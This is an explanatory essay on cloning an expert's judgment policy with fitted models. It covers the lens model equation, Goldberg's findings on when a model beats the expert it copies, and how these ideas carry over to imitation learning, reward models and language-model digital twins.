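# Cloning an expert's judgment policy: what a fitted model preserves and what it loses

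## What does it mean to clone an expert's judgment policy?

A judgment policy is the rule, explicit or not, that a person uses to turn information about a case into a judgment. Doctors have policies for judging how ill a patient is, and loan officers for judging who will repay. Cloning a policy means fitting a model to judgments the person has already made, then using the model to judge new cases in the person's place. Psychologists have built such models since the 1950s, mostly with simple statistics. AI developers now build them by training neural networks on records of human ratings, demonstrations and decisions. The older research bears on whether these newer systems acquire a trusted person's values by learning to judge as that person does.

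An admissions officer for a graduate program reads several hundred applications a year and gives each a score out of 100. For simplicity, suppose each file holds only three pieces of information she can use, which psychologists call *cues*: undergraduate grades, a test score and letters of reference. The officer couldn't write down a formula for her scores and may well doubt that there is one. But her past scores are on file, and they are enough to build a clone.

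### Capturing a policy

The procedure is called "policy capturing" or "judgment analysis". The analyst first chooses the cues, guessing what the officer might be responding to, and expresses each one as a number. Grades and test scores are already numbers, but somebody has to read the reference letters and rate them, say from 1 to 10. A cue left out at this stage can't receive a weight later, so careful researchers spend time on the choice. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a study of bail decisions by British judges in which the researchers read the legal guidelines, interviewed judges and observed hearings. The researchers settled on nine cues, including the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community.

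The next step is to collect many judgments from the expert. In the bail study, 81 judges each decided 41 hypothetical cases. Seven were duplicates, which let the researchers check whether a judge would decide the same case the same way twice. They kept another seven out of the fitting to test the finished models. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers that used methods of this kind and found that the average participant had made 88 judgments.

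The analyst then regresses the judgments on the cues. Multiple linear regression finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the officer's actual scores. Suppose her scores average 60 with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10, and suppose the analyst expresses each cue as the number of standard deviations by which an applicant lies above or below the average applicant. The regression might return this:

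score = 60 + 6 × grades + 2 × test + 5 × references

The numbers 6, 2 and 5 are the *fitted weights*. With the other cues held constant, a one-standard-deviation improvement in grades adds six points to an applicant's score, while the same improvement in the test score adds only two.

A new applicant has grades one standard deviation above average, a test score one and a half above, and references one below. The clone's score is 60 + 6 + 3 − 5 = 64, and the officer doesn't need to read the application. Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of the judge's own judgments *judgmental bootstrapping*, which is unrelated to the statistical resampling method called the bootstrap. The equation summarizes the officer's judgments, but the psychologist Paul Hoffman warned as early as 1960 against reading such an equation as a description of how the judge thinks.

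The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a clone much like this one for several years, after applications to its PhD program had outgrown the time faculty had to read them. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) fitted a logistic regression, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to 1,467 past applications and the admissions committee's decisions on them. The cues included grades, test scores, the applicant's previous institutions and the words in the letters of recommendation. Each file became a list of 427 numbers, and the fitting procedure gave nonzero weights to only 58 of them.

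On 588 new applicants in 2013, the model correctly predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions, but the committee admitted only 92 people, so predicting rejection for everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. The scores are more informative than the decisions. GRADE's score came within 0.2 points of the human reviewer's, on a five-point scale, for 40% of files, while human reviewers came that close to one another 50.3% of the time. This comparison may somewhat overstate the model's agreement with reviewers, since they could see its score as they worked.

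The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, Texas Standard reported, and announced the change in a reply to a Twitter thread criticizing algorithms in admissions. One critic quoted by Inside Higher Ed objected that people encode their own biases in such systems. This objection applies especially to a clone, because nothing in a model built only to predict the committee's decisions separates the committee's good habits from its bad ones.

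### The lens model

The procedure so far doesn't test whether the officer predicts well. For that, the program needs a *criterion*, the true outcome that a judgment is meant to predict. Suppose faculty members rate every student's research after three years, and the officer's scores are meant to predict those ratings. The same three cues can now be used to model both her scores and the students' later research.

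The standard framework for comparing them is the *lens model*. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace it to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's research on perception and an earlier analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. A person can't directly access an object's size or distance and has to infer them from imperfect cues, such as the image on the retina. The cues stand between the person and the object like a lens, and Brunswik thought psychologists should study how the cues relate to the object as carefully as how the person uses them. Clinicians took up these ideas sooner than he expected. In the preface to the second edition of his book on experimental design, Brunswik (1956) explained that he had included a chapter on clinical applications because of their lively response to the first edition.

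In a 1955 paper, his student Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment instead of perception. Ten clinical psychologists had each judged the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and the patients had also taken an IQ test, which supplied the criterion. As Dhami and Mumpower recount, the median correlation between a clinician's judgments and the IQ scores was 0.47. The best linear combination of four Rorschach cues correlated with IQ at 0.479, so the typical clinician did about as well as those four cues allowed. Hammond then fitted an equation to each clinician's judgments of 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's judgments of the other 39. The median correlation between predicted and actual judgments was 0.85, much higher than the correlation between the clinicians' judgments and IQ.

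In the 1960s Hammond and his colleagues, and then Ledyard Tucker, turned the comparison into the *lens model equation*:

ra = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The equation uses two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the judgments and one to predict the criterion. Each letter in the equation is a correlation. The table lists the admissions officer's value for each one, next to the averages that Karelaia and Hogarth found across 259 judgment tasks.

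| Term | Name | What it measures | Officer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ra | achievement | correlation between the judgments and the criterion | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Re | predictability | how well a linear model of the cues predicts the criterion | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Rs | consistency | how well a linear model of the cues predicts the judgments | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| G | matching | correlation between the two linear models' predictions | 0.82 | 0.81 |
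| C | residual agreement | correlation between what the two linear models leave unexplained | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The officer's weights, in standard deviations of her own scores, are 0.6 for grades, 0.2 for the test and 0.5 for references. Suppose the corresponding weights for later research are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so she overrates references and underrates the test. To keep the arithmetic short, we also assume that the cues are uncorrelated, though real cues seldom are. Rs is then the square root of 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.5², or 0.81, and Re is 0.65 by the same method. Multiplying the two weights for each cue and adding the products gives 0.30 + 0.08 + 0.05 = 0.43. G is this sum divided by Re times Rs, or 0.82.

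The first half of the equation, G·Re·Rs, is the part of the officer's success that a weighted sum can account for, and it comes to 0.43. Re limits it because three cues don't fully determine how a research career will go, and G limits it because she has the weights somewhat wrong. Rs, her consistency, also limits it. Rs falls below 1 if she gives identical files different scores, responds to something other than the cues, or combines the cues in a way that no weighted sum can express.

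The second half distinguishes these cases. If the officer departs from her own equation on a whim, her departures will be unrelated to how students turn out, and C will be zero. If she sometimes spots a real sign of promise that the cues don't capture, her departures will tend to go in the same direction as the students' surprises, and C will be positive. In the example, C is 0.10, so the second half adds about 0.05, and her achievement is 0.48.

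The clone always applies her weights exactly, so its Rs is 1 and its correlation with the criterion is G·Re. For the officer's clone that is 0.53, higher than her own 0.48, and researchers have often found the same pattern with real experts. But if C were 0.30 and everything else stayed the same, the officer would reach 0.57 and be more accurate than her clone.

Researchers now apply the same equation to language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) includes a task in which models tell truthful reviews from deceptive ones. After post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, all the models in the analysis made a more extreme version of the officer's mistake with references. They treated length and detail as signs of a truthful review, though this cue had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03), and ignored first-person pronouns, the most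 valid single cue (−0.33).

### Clones in machine learning

AI researchers' most general term for this is *imitation learning*, which Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define as a way for an agent to acquire a policy by observing and imitating an expert. The data are typically pairs of states (the situations the expert faced) and actions (what the expert did). For the admissions officer, the state is a file and the action is a score. In behavioral cloning, the simplest variety, the developer uses these pairs as examples for ordinary supervised learning. The developer adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average difference between its actions and the expert's (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

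The regression did this with the officer's scores. A neural network is larger and may have millions of parameters, while the officer's equation had three weights and a constant. In many imitation problems, actions also affect what the expert sees next. A driver who turns the wheel changes the view ahead, but giving one file a score of 64 doesn't change the next file.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish copying how an expert acts from working out why. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts the second by trying to recover the expert's objective, and then trains a new policy to pursue it. This sounds much closer to acquiring someone's values, but it works only if the expert pursues some objective well enough for it to show in their behavior.

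A *reward model* assigns a response a single number meant to reflect how much people would like it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) describes the usual method. People pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the developer fits the model so that the preferred responses get higher numbers. The Bradley–Terry model relates these numbers to choices by making the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half, and if they differ by 1, the higher-scoring response is preferred about 73% of the time. One could clone the admissions officer this way by showing her applicants two at a time. Unlike the psychologists, developers then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, so they use the fitted policy both to judge responses and as a training target.

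Personalized reward models are very similar to policy capturing. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a network turns each response into 4,096 numbers. The fitting procedure finds a few directions among those numbers that matter for people's choices, and each user gets a weight for each direction. The reward is the weighted sum of the response's values along those directions. The directions serve as cues, except that no analyst chose them and they have no names.

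On two large collections of real preferences, however, the personal weights were useless. When Eldagla and colleagues removed them and kept only the weights that all users shared, accuracy on new comparisons in one collection changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method can find strong individual differences. In a test with artificial users whose tastes the researchers had planted, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 points. The researchers don't rule out that real people differ in weaker ways, or in ways their setup couldn't detect. Still, a reward model meant to capture one person's policy may have captured the crowd's instead, so any claim that it captured the person's needs evidence. The shortage of data makes this problem worse. *One Adapts to Any* notes that a separate model for each user tends to overfit because each user supplies only a few comparisons.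 By contrast, the officer's equation had only four numbers to estimate from hundreds of scores.

Researchers can also apply judgment analysis to people's ratings of AI responses, treating the ratings as the judgments and features of the responses as the cues. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) draws on judgment analysis in this way.

The last counterpart is a language model prompted or fine-tuned to judge as one person does. Prompting involves no estimation. The prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) contains a participant's personal details, up to seven messages with the participant's ratings, and an instruction to simulate the participant when rating a new message. To clone the officer this way, one would paste some of her scored files into a prompt and ask for a score on the next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the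 person's judgments. These models are often called digital twins, and *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes every such twin as a lossy representation by design, since no set of inputs captures a whole person.

Virginia Tech (2025) announced that a language model would score applicants' essays on a 12-point scale alongside one human reader, and that a second human would step in whenever the two scores differed by more than two points. The university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric, according to Fortune (2025). Admissions staff still decide whom to admit.

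The main difference between these models and the officer's equation is that the models work directly from the file. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a judgment into perception, which is how a judge sees a response on attributes such as clarity or correctness, and prioritization, which is how much each attribute counts. In the officer's case, the analyst had already rated the letters, so the equation only had to weight the ratings. A language model has to both rate a letter's warmth and weight that rating. It can go wrong at either step, and the score alone doesn't show which.

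Assessing attributes and weighting them separately seems to help. Cao and colleagues used 21 language models to assess the attributes, then fitted new weights to those assessments. Average agreement with reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, higher than with fine-tuning or a rubric in the prompt.

*Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker hint in the same direction. The study built prompted twins of 710 people and had them hold simulated first conversations. These conversations were informative about which pairs of people would get along, but when the twins were asked which of two people had liked the other more, they were right only 53 to 54% of the time, hardly better than chance. The twins' answers were somewhat useful in a small regression that was fitted to other real conversations and also used each person's past ratings, but the gain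 was barely distinguishable from zero.

### Four meanings of "preserve"

The claim that a clone preserves the officer's judgment can mean that it gives new applicants about the scores she would have given. This is the easiest claim to test, and it is the one behind Hammond's 0.85. It can also mean that the clone is as accurate as she is. These two claims differ in practice. The officer's clone agrees with her scores at 0.81, so it departs from her verdicts fairly often, yet it predicts research better than she does.

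A third possibility is that the clone gives the cues the same weights as the expert does. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, argue that organizations should care about this because a language model can reach the right decision while weighing the facts quite differently from the organization using it. They fit the same kind of regression to the organization's past decisions and to the model's, and compare the two lists of weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they point in opposing directions. A second clone of the officer might ignore references and give more weight to grades. If applicants with good grades also tend to have good references, its decisions will be much like hers, and only a comparison of weights could reveal the difference.

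The fourth meaning, that the clone has the same values, is the hardest to pin down. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a judgment policy as reflecting the judge's goals, values, training and experience, and a fitted weight mixes all of these together. The officer's weight of 5 for references might come from a belief that good letters predict good research, or from a conviction that a university owes a chance to people whose teachers vouch for them. Her clone would be the same equation in both cases, but if she learned tomorrow that letters predict nothing, she would drop the weight in the first case and keep it in the second.

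Value judgments are also difficult to check. In a few years we can check a forecast that an applicant will finish the degree, but no later event will show whether the applicant deserves the last place. Without an outcome to use as a criterion, the analyst has no data for the criterion side of the lens model. The analyst can still estimate the officer's weights and her consistency, but not achievement, predictability, matching or residual agreement.

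According to Dhami and Mumpower, researchers most often use the lens model without outcome data. The outcome may arrive after the study ends, the cases may be hypothetical, or ethics or law may prevent researchers from collecting the outcome. Sometimes there is no correct answer. Researchers can then replace the criterion with a second judge and use the equation to study how far the two agree and why they disagree. Hammond did this in a 1955 paper with a physician and a psychologist. However, two judges can agree and both be wrong. When there is no correct answer, it may not even make sense to call them wrong.

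Doherty and colleagues describe an investigation of faculty pay at Bowling Green State University that relied on clones under these conditions. In the 1970s, 42 faculty volunteers assigned salaries to 175 profiles of colleagues that didn't mention gender. The researchers fitted an equation to each volunteer's judgments, applied the equations to 349 faculty members and compared the results with their actual salaries. They found a modest degree of sex bias, and the university adjusted some salaries. Two years later, the vice president asked the researchers to run the equations again to settle a claim by someone who had taken no part in the original study. There was no true salary to check the answer against, so its authority rested only on the judgments of the 42 volunteers.

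## Why can a model of an expert be more accurate than the expert?

In the admissions example, the officer's scores correlate at 0.48 with ratings of students' later research, and her clone's scores correlate at 0.53. The analyst built the clone entirely from the officer's judgments and never used the research ratings, so the extra accuracy can't come from new information about the applicants.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, explained how a model can be more accurate than the expert it copies. He described a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who rates the risk that each caller will attempt suicide. Suppose the ratings correlate at about 0.40 with what callers later do, but the center has no reliable records of outcomes. The ratings can still be improved without those records. The psychologist is sometimes tired, bored or distracted, and may rate two identical callers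 differently. These fluctuations have nothing to do with the callers, so they can only lower the correlation. A regression fitted to hundreds of ratings largely averages out the fluctuations and keeps the recurring pattern.

The regression also drops anything the psychologist knows that a weighted sum of the cues can't express. Whether the clone is more accurate than the psychologist depends on which of the two losses affects accuracy more.

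### Goldberg's condition

The comparison follows from the lens model equation. With Rs at 1, the clone's validity, meaning its correlation with the criterion, is G·Re.

Subtracting the expert's own achievement, ra, gives the clone's gain:

gain = G·Re·(1−Rs) − C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The expression before the minus sign is the *noise removed*, the accuracy the expert loses by departing from her own weighted sum. The expression after it is the *knowledge discarded*, the accuracy she regains when those departures reflect something true about the case. For the officer, the noise removed is 0.10 and the knowledge discarded is 0.05, so her clone's accuracy is a little over 0.05 higher than hers.

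"Noise" is a slightly loose word here, because it can include consistent habits. The officer might always mark down applicants whose test scores are much better than their grades, even if that gap has nothing to do with how their research turns out. A weighted sum can't express this habit, so the clone drops it and gains accuracy, just as it does by dropping her random inconsistencies.

Setting the gain to zero shows how much extra knowledge an expert needs in order to match the clone:

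break-even C = G·Re / √(1−Re²) × √((1−Rs)/(1+Rs))

For the officer, this threshold is 0.23. She is more accurate than her clone if the correlation between her departures from the equation and the students' surprises is higher than that.

Goldberg described two extreme cases. If a weighted sum of the cues predicts the expert's judgments perfectly (Rs = 1), the clone makes the same judgments as the expert and can't be more accurate. If a weighted sum of the cues determines the outcome completely (Re = 1), extra knowledge can't improve the prediction, and the clone is more accurate than any inconsistent judge whose judgments have some validity.

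An experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in 1961 came close to the case where Re is 1, even though the true rule wasn't a weighted sum. They taught people to estimate the values of ellipses, which depended on products of each ellipse's size, shape and shade. By the end of training, one subject's estimates correlated with the true values at 0.84, and a linear model of those estimates reached 0.89. Dawes reports in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that the best weighted sum correlated with the true values at 0.97. The subject may well have learned something about how the features combined, but a weighted sum already captured almost all of the variation in the true values.

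### A test with 29 clinicians

To find out whether real experts meet the condition, Goldberg used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. The correct answers were known because every patient had a clear diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire that yielded 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

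Meehl had picked this task because it seemed poorly suited to weighted sums. Clinicians believed that the two diagnoses differed in the pattern across the scales, which adding up single scores would miss. Later research didn't support this, but the psychologists in the study believed it and presumably tried to judge by the pattern.

Goldberg fitted a regression model to each psychologist's ratings. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnosis at 0.28, and the typical model's predictions at 0.31. The best weighted sum of the 11 scores, fitted directly to the diagnoses, reached 0.46.

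On average, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. The noise removed is therefore 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23, or 0.07, and the knowledge discarded is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.05. Before rounding, the formula gives a difference of a little under 0.03, which matches what Goldberg found when he compared the correlations directly.

A gain of 0.03 is small, but 25 of the 29 clones were more accurate than the psychologists they were modeled on, and the other four were less accurate by about 0.01 at most. The gains came from cases where the clone and the psychologist disagreed, since a clone that reproduced every verdict would have been exactly as accurate as the psychologist.

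The result was different in a sample of 181 patients, where the typical clone reached only 0.13 and the typical psychologist reached 0.20. C was 0.19 in that sample, far higher than in the data as a whole. The psychologists and the questionnaire hadn't changed, so C must depend on the cases as well as the expert.

Goldberg also averaged the 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. This panel reached 0.35, better than the typical clone. A clone of the panel reached 0.33, slightly worse than the panel but still better than the typical psychologist. Averaging had already canceled most of the individual lapses, so the panel's Rs was 0.89 and a regression had little noise left to remove. The panel's C was 0.13, higher than the typical psychologist's, presumably because averaging preserves whatever valid knowledge the members share. An institution that can have several people judge each case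 may therefore do better by averaging their judgments than by cloning one of them. If it can't, Goldberg suggested cloning the panel, which takes up the experts' time only once.

Goldberg had first tested the clones on the same patients he used to fit them, which could overstate their accuracy. He therefore fitted each clone to half the patients and tested it on the other half, then repeated this, fitting the clones to smaller fractions. Clones fitted to half the patients were more accurate than their psychologists in 86% of comparisons. Clones fitted to only a tenth, or 86 patients, were still more accurate in 72%.

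The clones' advantage was more limited in a smaller sample of 200 patients, on which the psychologists were most accurate. When fitted to all 200 patients, every clone was more accurate than its psychologist, by 0.05 on average. When only 33 patients were used to estimate the 11 weights, the clones were more accurate in 62% of comparisons on the remaining patients, and the average gain fell to 0.01. Even in these tests, the new patients came from the same hospitals and clinics as the patients used for fitting.

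### The dispute over loan officers

A 1976 study by Libby seemed to be a clear counterexample. As Dawes recounts, Libby asked 43 loan officers, 16 from small banks in Illinois and 27 from large ones in Philadelphia, to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. Half of the firms did. The officers saw five financial ratios that they had requested. They classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, compared with 72% for their clones, and 77% of the officers were more accurate than their own clones. Libby suggested that the officers might have been too skilled, and bankruptcy too predictable, for the method to help.

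Goldberg reanalyzed the data the same year and got the opposite result. Many of the ratios had highly skewed distributions, with most firms bunched together and a few far out. After he rescaled the ratios to bring their distributions closer to a bell curve and refitted the clones, 72% of the clones beat the officers.

Rescaling matters so much because a loan officer may care a great deal whether a firm's assets are equal to its debts or twice as large, but hardly at all whether they are 11 or 12 times as large. A single weight on the raw ratio treats both differences alike. Rescaling makes the difference among ordinary firms count for more, so a weighted sum can match the officer's reasoning more closely. Some of what had seemed like knowledge a linear model couldn't capture was probably an artifact of the units.

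Goldberg rescaled the ratios after seeing Libby's result, which calls for a little caution. But he didn't need to know which firms had failed to do this, so an analyst building a clone could have done the same from the start. The dispute mostly shows how much a clone's accuracy depends on the way the analyst expresses the cues. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, which was better than either the officers or Libby's clones did.

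### How large is the gain?

The studies closest to the admissions example found larger gains than Goldberg's. Dawes describes one in which psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' first-year grades from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. Their predictions correlated with the actual grades at 0.33 on average, compared with 0.50 for their clones' predictions, and every clone was more accurate than its judge. At the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings correlated with later faculty ratings at 0.19 and a clone of the committee reached 0.25, although Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 students. In these studies, random weights with only their signs fixed in advance did about as well as weights fitted to the judges, so a gain doesn't prove that the expert's weights were good.

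Reviews have mostly found gains too. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) cites three studies in which the method improved companies' production decisions. Clones were more accurate than people in eight of the 11 tasks it reviewed, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one.

The broadest evidence comes from Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, in which the clones' average validity was 0.64 and the judges' average achievement was 0.55. The averages in the earlier table come from the same paper. It covers 259 tasks from 78 papers, while the article they published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers, so the article's averages may differ a little.

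The overall average combines very different results for novices and experts. The clone's average gain was 0.11 in the 200 tasks with novice judges, 0.05 in the 29 tasks where judges had some training, and 0.01 in the 27 tasks with experts. Average C rose from 0.03 for novices to 0.17 for experts.

The table puts both groups' averages into Goldberg's formula, along with his own figures.

| Judge | G | Re | Rs | C | Noise removed | Knowledge discarded | Gain | Break-even C |
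|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical psychologist (Goldberg) | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Panel of 29 (Goldberg) | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Experts (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Novices (Karelaia and Hogarth) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.39 |

The rows for experts and novices are only illustrative, because multiplying averages together doesn't give the average of the products. The formula gives gains of 0.02 for experts and 0.13 for novices, while averaging the gains task by task gives 0.01 and 0.11. But the rows help to show why the groups differ. If the experts' C had been 0.03, like the novices', their clones' gain would have been about 0.07, so the experts' extra knowledge accounts for roughly half of the difference. The rest arises because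 the experts were more consistent, which left less noise to remove, and because their weighted sums predicted the outcome less well (0.50 against 0.67), so removing noise improved accuracy less.

The smaller gain for experts may not be due to expertise itself, because the experts and novices were mostly doing different tasks. Many of the novices took part in laboratory experiments in which the researchers had constructed the criterion, often in such a way that extra knowledge couldn't improve accuracy. When an experimental paper didn't report C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed that it was zero, so some of the novices' low C was assumed rather than measured. When they held other features of the tasks constant, greater expertise still went with a smaller gain, but the effect was only 0.02 or 0.03.

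The average gain was also larger when researchers gave judges the cue values (0.10) than when judges had to work them out themselves (0.05). C was 0.03 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. Someone who reads a whole file can pick up things that the analyst never turned into a number, as the admissions officer can when she reads the letters herself.

### A second meta-analysis

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) left out experiments in which judges received feedback or could learn as they went, because people at work rarely get quick and reliable feedback. That left 52 tasks from 35 studies, with 532 experts and 578 novices. The average gain was 0.07, with 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices, a pattern similar to Karelaia and Hogarth's.

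For experts, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10, so on these data clones of experts might on average be no better than the experts, or even somewhat worse. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the clone was more accurate in 42 of the 52 tasks, but by the individual gains they list, it was more accurate in 35, equal to two decimal places in six and less accurate in 11. In one of the studies where clones did badly, ten clinicians and five students judged people's IQ from their responses to the Rorschach test. The clones were 0.14 to 0.19 less accurate than the judges, and the students' clones did no better than the clinicians'.

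Kaufmann and Wittmann also give a much higher estimate of the gain, 0.23, for a subset of 44 tasks. That estimate uses corrections from Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. Correlations are weaker when measurements are unreliable or when a continuous quantity is split into two categories, and the corrections estimate what the correlations would have been without such problems. The 0.23 is therefore an estimate for idealized data, so a university that cloned its admissions officer's judgment policy shouldn't expect a gain that large in its own records.

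In the corrected figures, experts gain more than novices (0.22 against 0.17). The corrections can't fully explain this reversal, because experts already gained more in the same subset before the corrections (0.13 against 0.02). The subset leaves out some tasks, and this analysis also averages the components of the lens model before combining them, which can give a different result from averaging the gains. I put more weight on the task-by-task comparison, but the evidence that experts benefit less from cloning is clearly weaker than either pair of averages alone suggests.

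Both meta-analyses have another problem. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only new cases can really test a clone's validity, but they calculated G·Re from regressions on the original cases. Goldberg's results suggest that this makes little difference with hundreds of cases and 11 cues. But a quarter of Karelaia and Hogarth's tasks had about 25 or fewer judgments per person, and one of the studies in Kaufmann and Wittmann's list had 33 cases and 17 cues. With so few cases, a regression fits much of the judge's inconsistency along with the policy, so its weights can easily predict poorly on new cases.

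### Using a clone without outcome data

Cloning would be most useful where nobody has recorded the outcomes, since with good records an analyst could fit a model to the outcomes directly. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the mathematics of the lens model with evidence about how its components tend to be related, and concluded that cloning improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He therefore argued that people could safely apply it "blindly" when the outcome measure is missing or vague.

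The break-even values in the table show why he was so confident. A typical novice would need a C of 0.39 to match the clone, and the average is 0.03. A typical expert would need 0.23, and the average is 0.17, which is close enough that quite a few experts may be above the threshold. Kaufmann and Wittmann also note that Camerer's review included laboratory tasks. I think his conclusion holds well for inexperienced judges with a fixed list of cues, and less well for an experienced expert who can see the whole case.

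Without outcomes, an analyst can't calculate C, but asking the expert to judge some cases twice can help show whether the expert's departures from the model are random. Goldberg noted that a linear model often predicts a judge about as well as the judge's own reliability allows. When it does, most of the departures are random and the clone discards little. If the expert makes the same departures the second time, the model is missing part of the policy, but the repeated judgments can't show whether that part is insight or prejudice.

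### The errors that remain

Cloning removes an expert's inconsistency but keeps the expert's weights, including any mistaken ones. The officer's clone predicts research at 0.53, while the best weights on the same three cues would reach 0.65. The 0.12 difference comes from her mistaken weights, so fitting the clone to more of her judgments would not reduce it.

The same was true of Goldberg's psychologists. The least accurate of them reached 0.14 and the least accurate clone 0.16, still far below the 0.46 achievable from the test scores. Pooling several experts' judgments before fitting the clone evens out their individual quirks but doesn't correct mistakes they share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about a piece of information, a model of their decisions will also weight it wrongly.

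In an extreme case, Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, three pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients, coded nine features of each slide and rated how severe the disease was. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The correlation was practically zero (−0.001 in Kaufmann and colleagues' list). Cloning the pathologists' judgments didn't help, and Kaufmann and Wittmann list the gain as −0.01. Yet Dawes reports that the features the pathologists had coded did predict survival once Einhorn fitted the weights to the survival times instead of to the pathologists' ratings.

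## Does a close match show that the expert's weights were found?

Even with only two cues, a clone can match an expert's scores closely and still have very different weights, because different weights often produce nearly the same scores.

Suppose one admissions officer gives grades a weight of 0.7 and the test score a weight of 0.3, and a colleague does the reverse. Both cues are standardized, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the two officers' scores A and B:

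A = 0.7 × grades + 0.3 × test

B = 0.3 × grades + 0.7 × test

If the cues correlate at r, the covariance of A and B is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 + (0.7² + 0.3²)r, or 0.42 + 0.58r. The variance of each score is 0.58 + 0.42r. The correlation between the two officers' scores is the covariance divided by the variance.

| Correlation between the cues | Covariance of A and B | Variance of each score | Correlation of A and B |
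|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.42 + 0.464 = 0.884 | 0.58 + 0.336 = 0.916 | 0.965 |
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| −0.8 | 0.42 − 0.464 = −0.044 | 0.58 − 0.336 = 0.244 | −0.18 |

The weights are the same in every row, but the officers go from near-perfect agreement to mild disagreement. A equals 0.5 × (grades + test) + 0.2 × (grades − test), and B subtracts the second term instead of adding it. So the officers agree about the sum of the two cues and disagree only about the gap between them. When the cues correlate at 0.8, applicants differ a lot in the sum and very little in the gap. If the cues follow bell curves, only about 0.2% of applicants have grades and test scores two or more standard deviations apart. That share rises to 16% when the cues are unrelated and 29% when they correlate at −0.8.

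Real judgments are also inconsistent, which makes the two policies even harder to tell apart. Suppose a clone with the first officer's true weights correlates with her actual scores at 0.81. If her departures from the equation are unrelated to the cues, a clone with her colleague's weights would reach 0.81 × 0.965, or 0.78. Hammond's figure of 0.85 for clinicians and their models is high for predicting verdicts, but many sets of weights could have produced a similar figure.

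### The flat maximum

Researchers call this the *flat maximum*. If we plotted a model's accuracy against its weights, the area around the highest point would be broad and nearly flat, so weights some way from the best ones would be almost as accurate.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, shows why with a single standardized cue. A wrong weight reduces the share of variance explained by the square of the weight's error. If the right weight is 0.9, the model explains 81% of the variance with that weight, and still explains 80% with a weight of 0.8 or 1.0. With several cues, errors can also offset each other. An officer who overrates grades and underrates the test will make few bad predictions if the same applicants tend to do well on both.

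Samuel Wilks had proved more generally in 1938 that, with enough positively correlated cues, almost any positive weights give nearly the same predictions. For example, if ten cues all correlate with each other at 0.5 and two sets of weights are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the two sets of scores will typically correlate at about 0.97. With 50 cues, the figure is about 0.99. If the cues are uncorrelated, it stays near 0.75 however many there are, so the close agreement depends on the cues being correlated.

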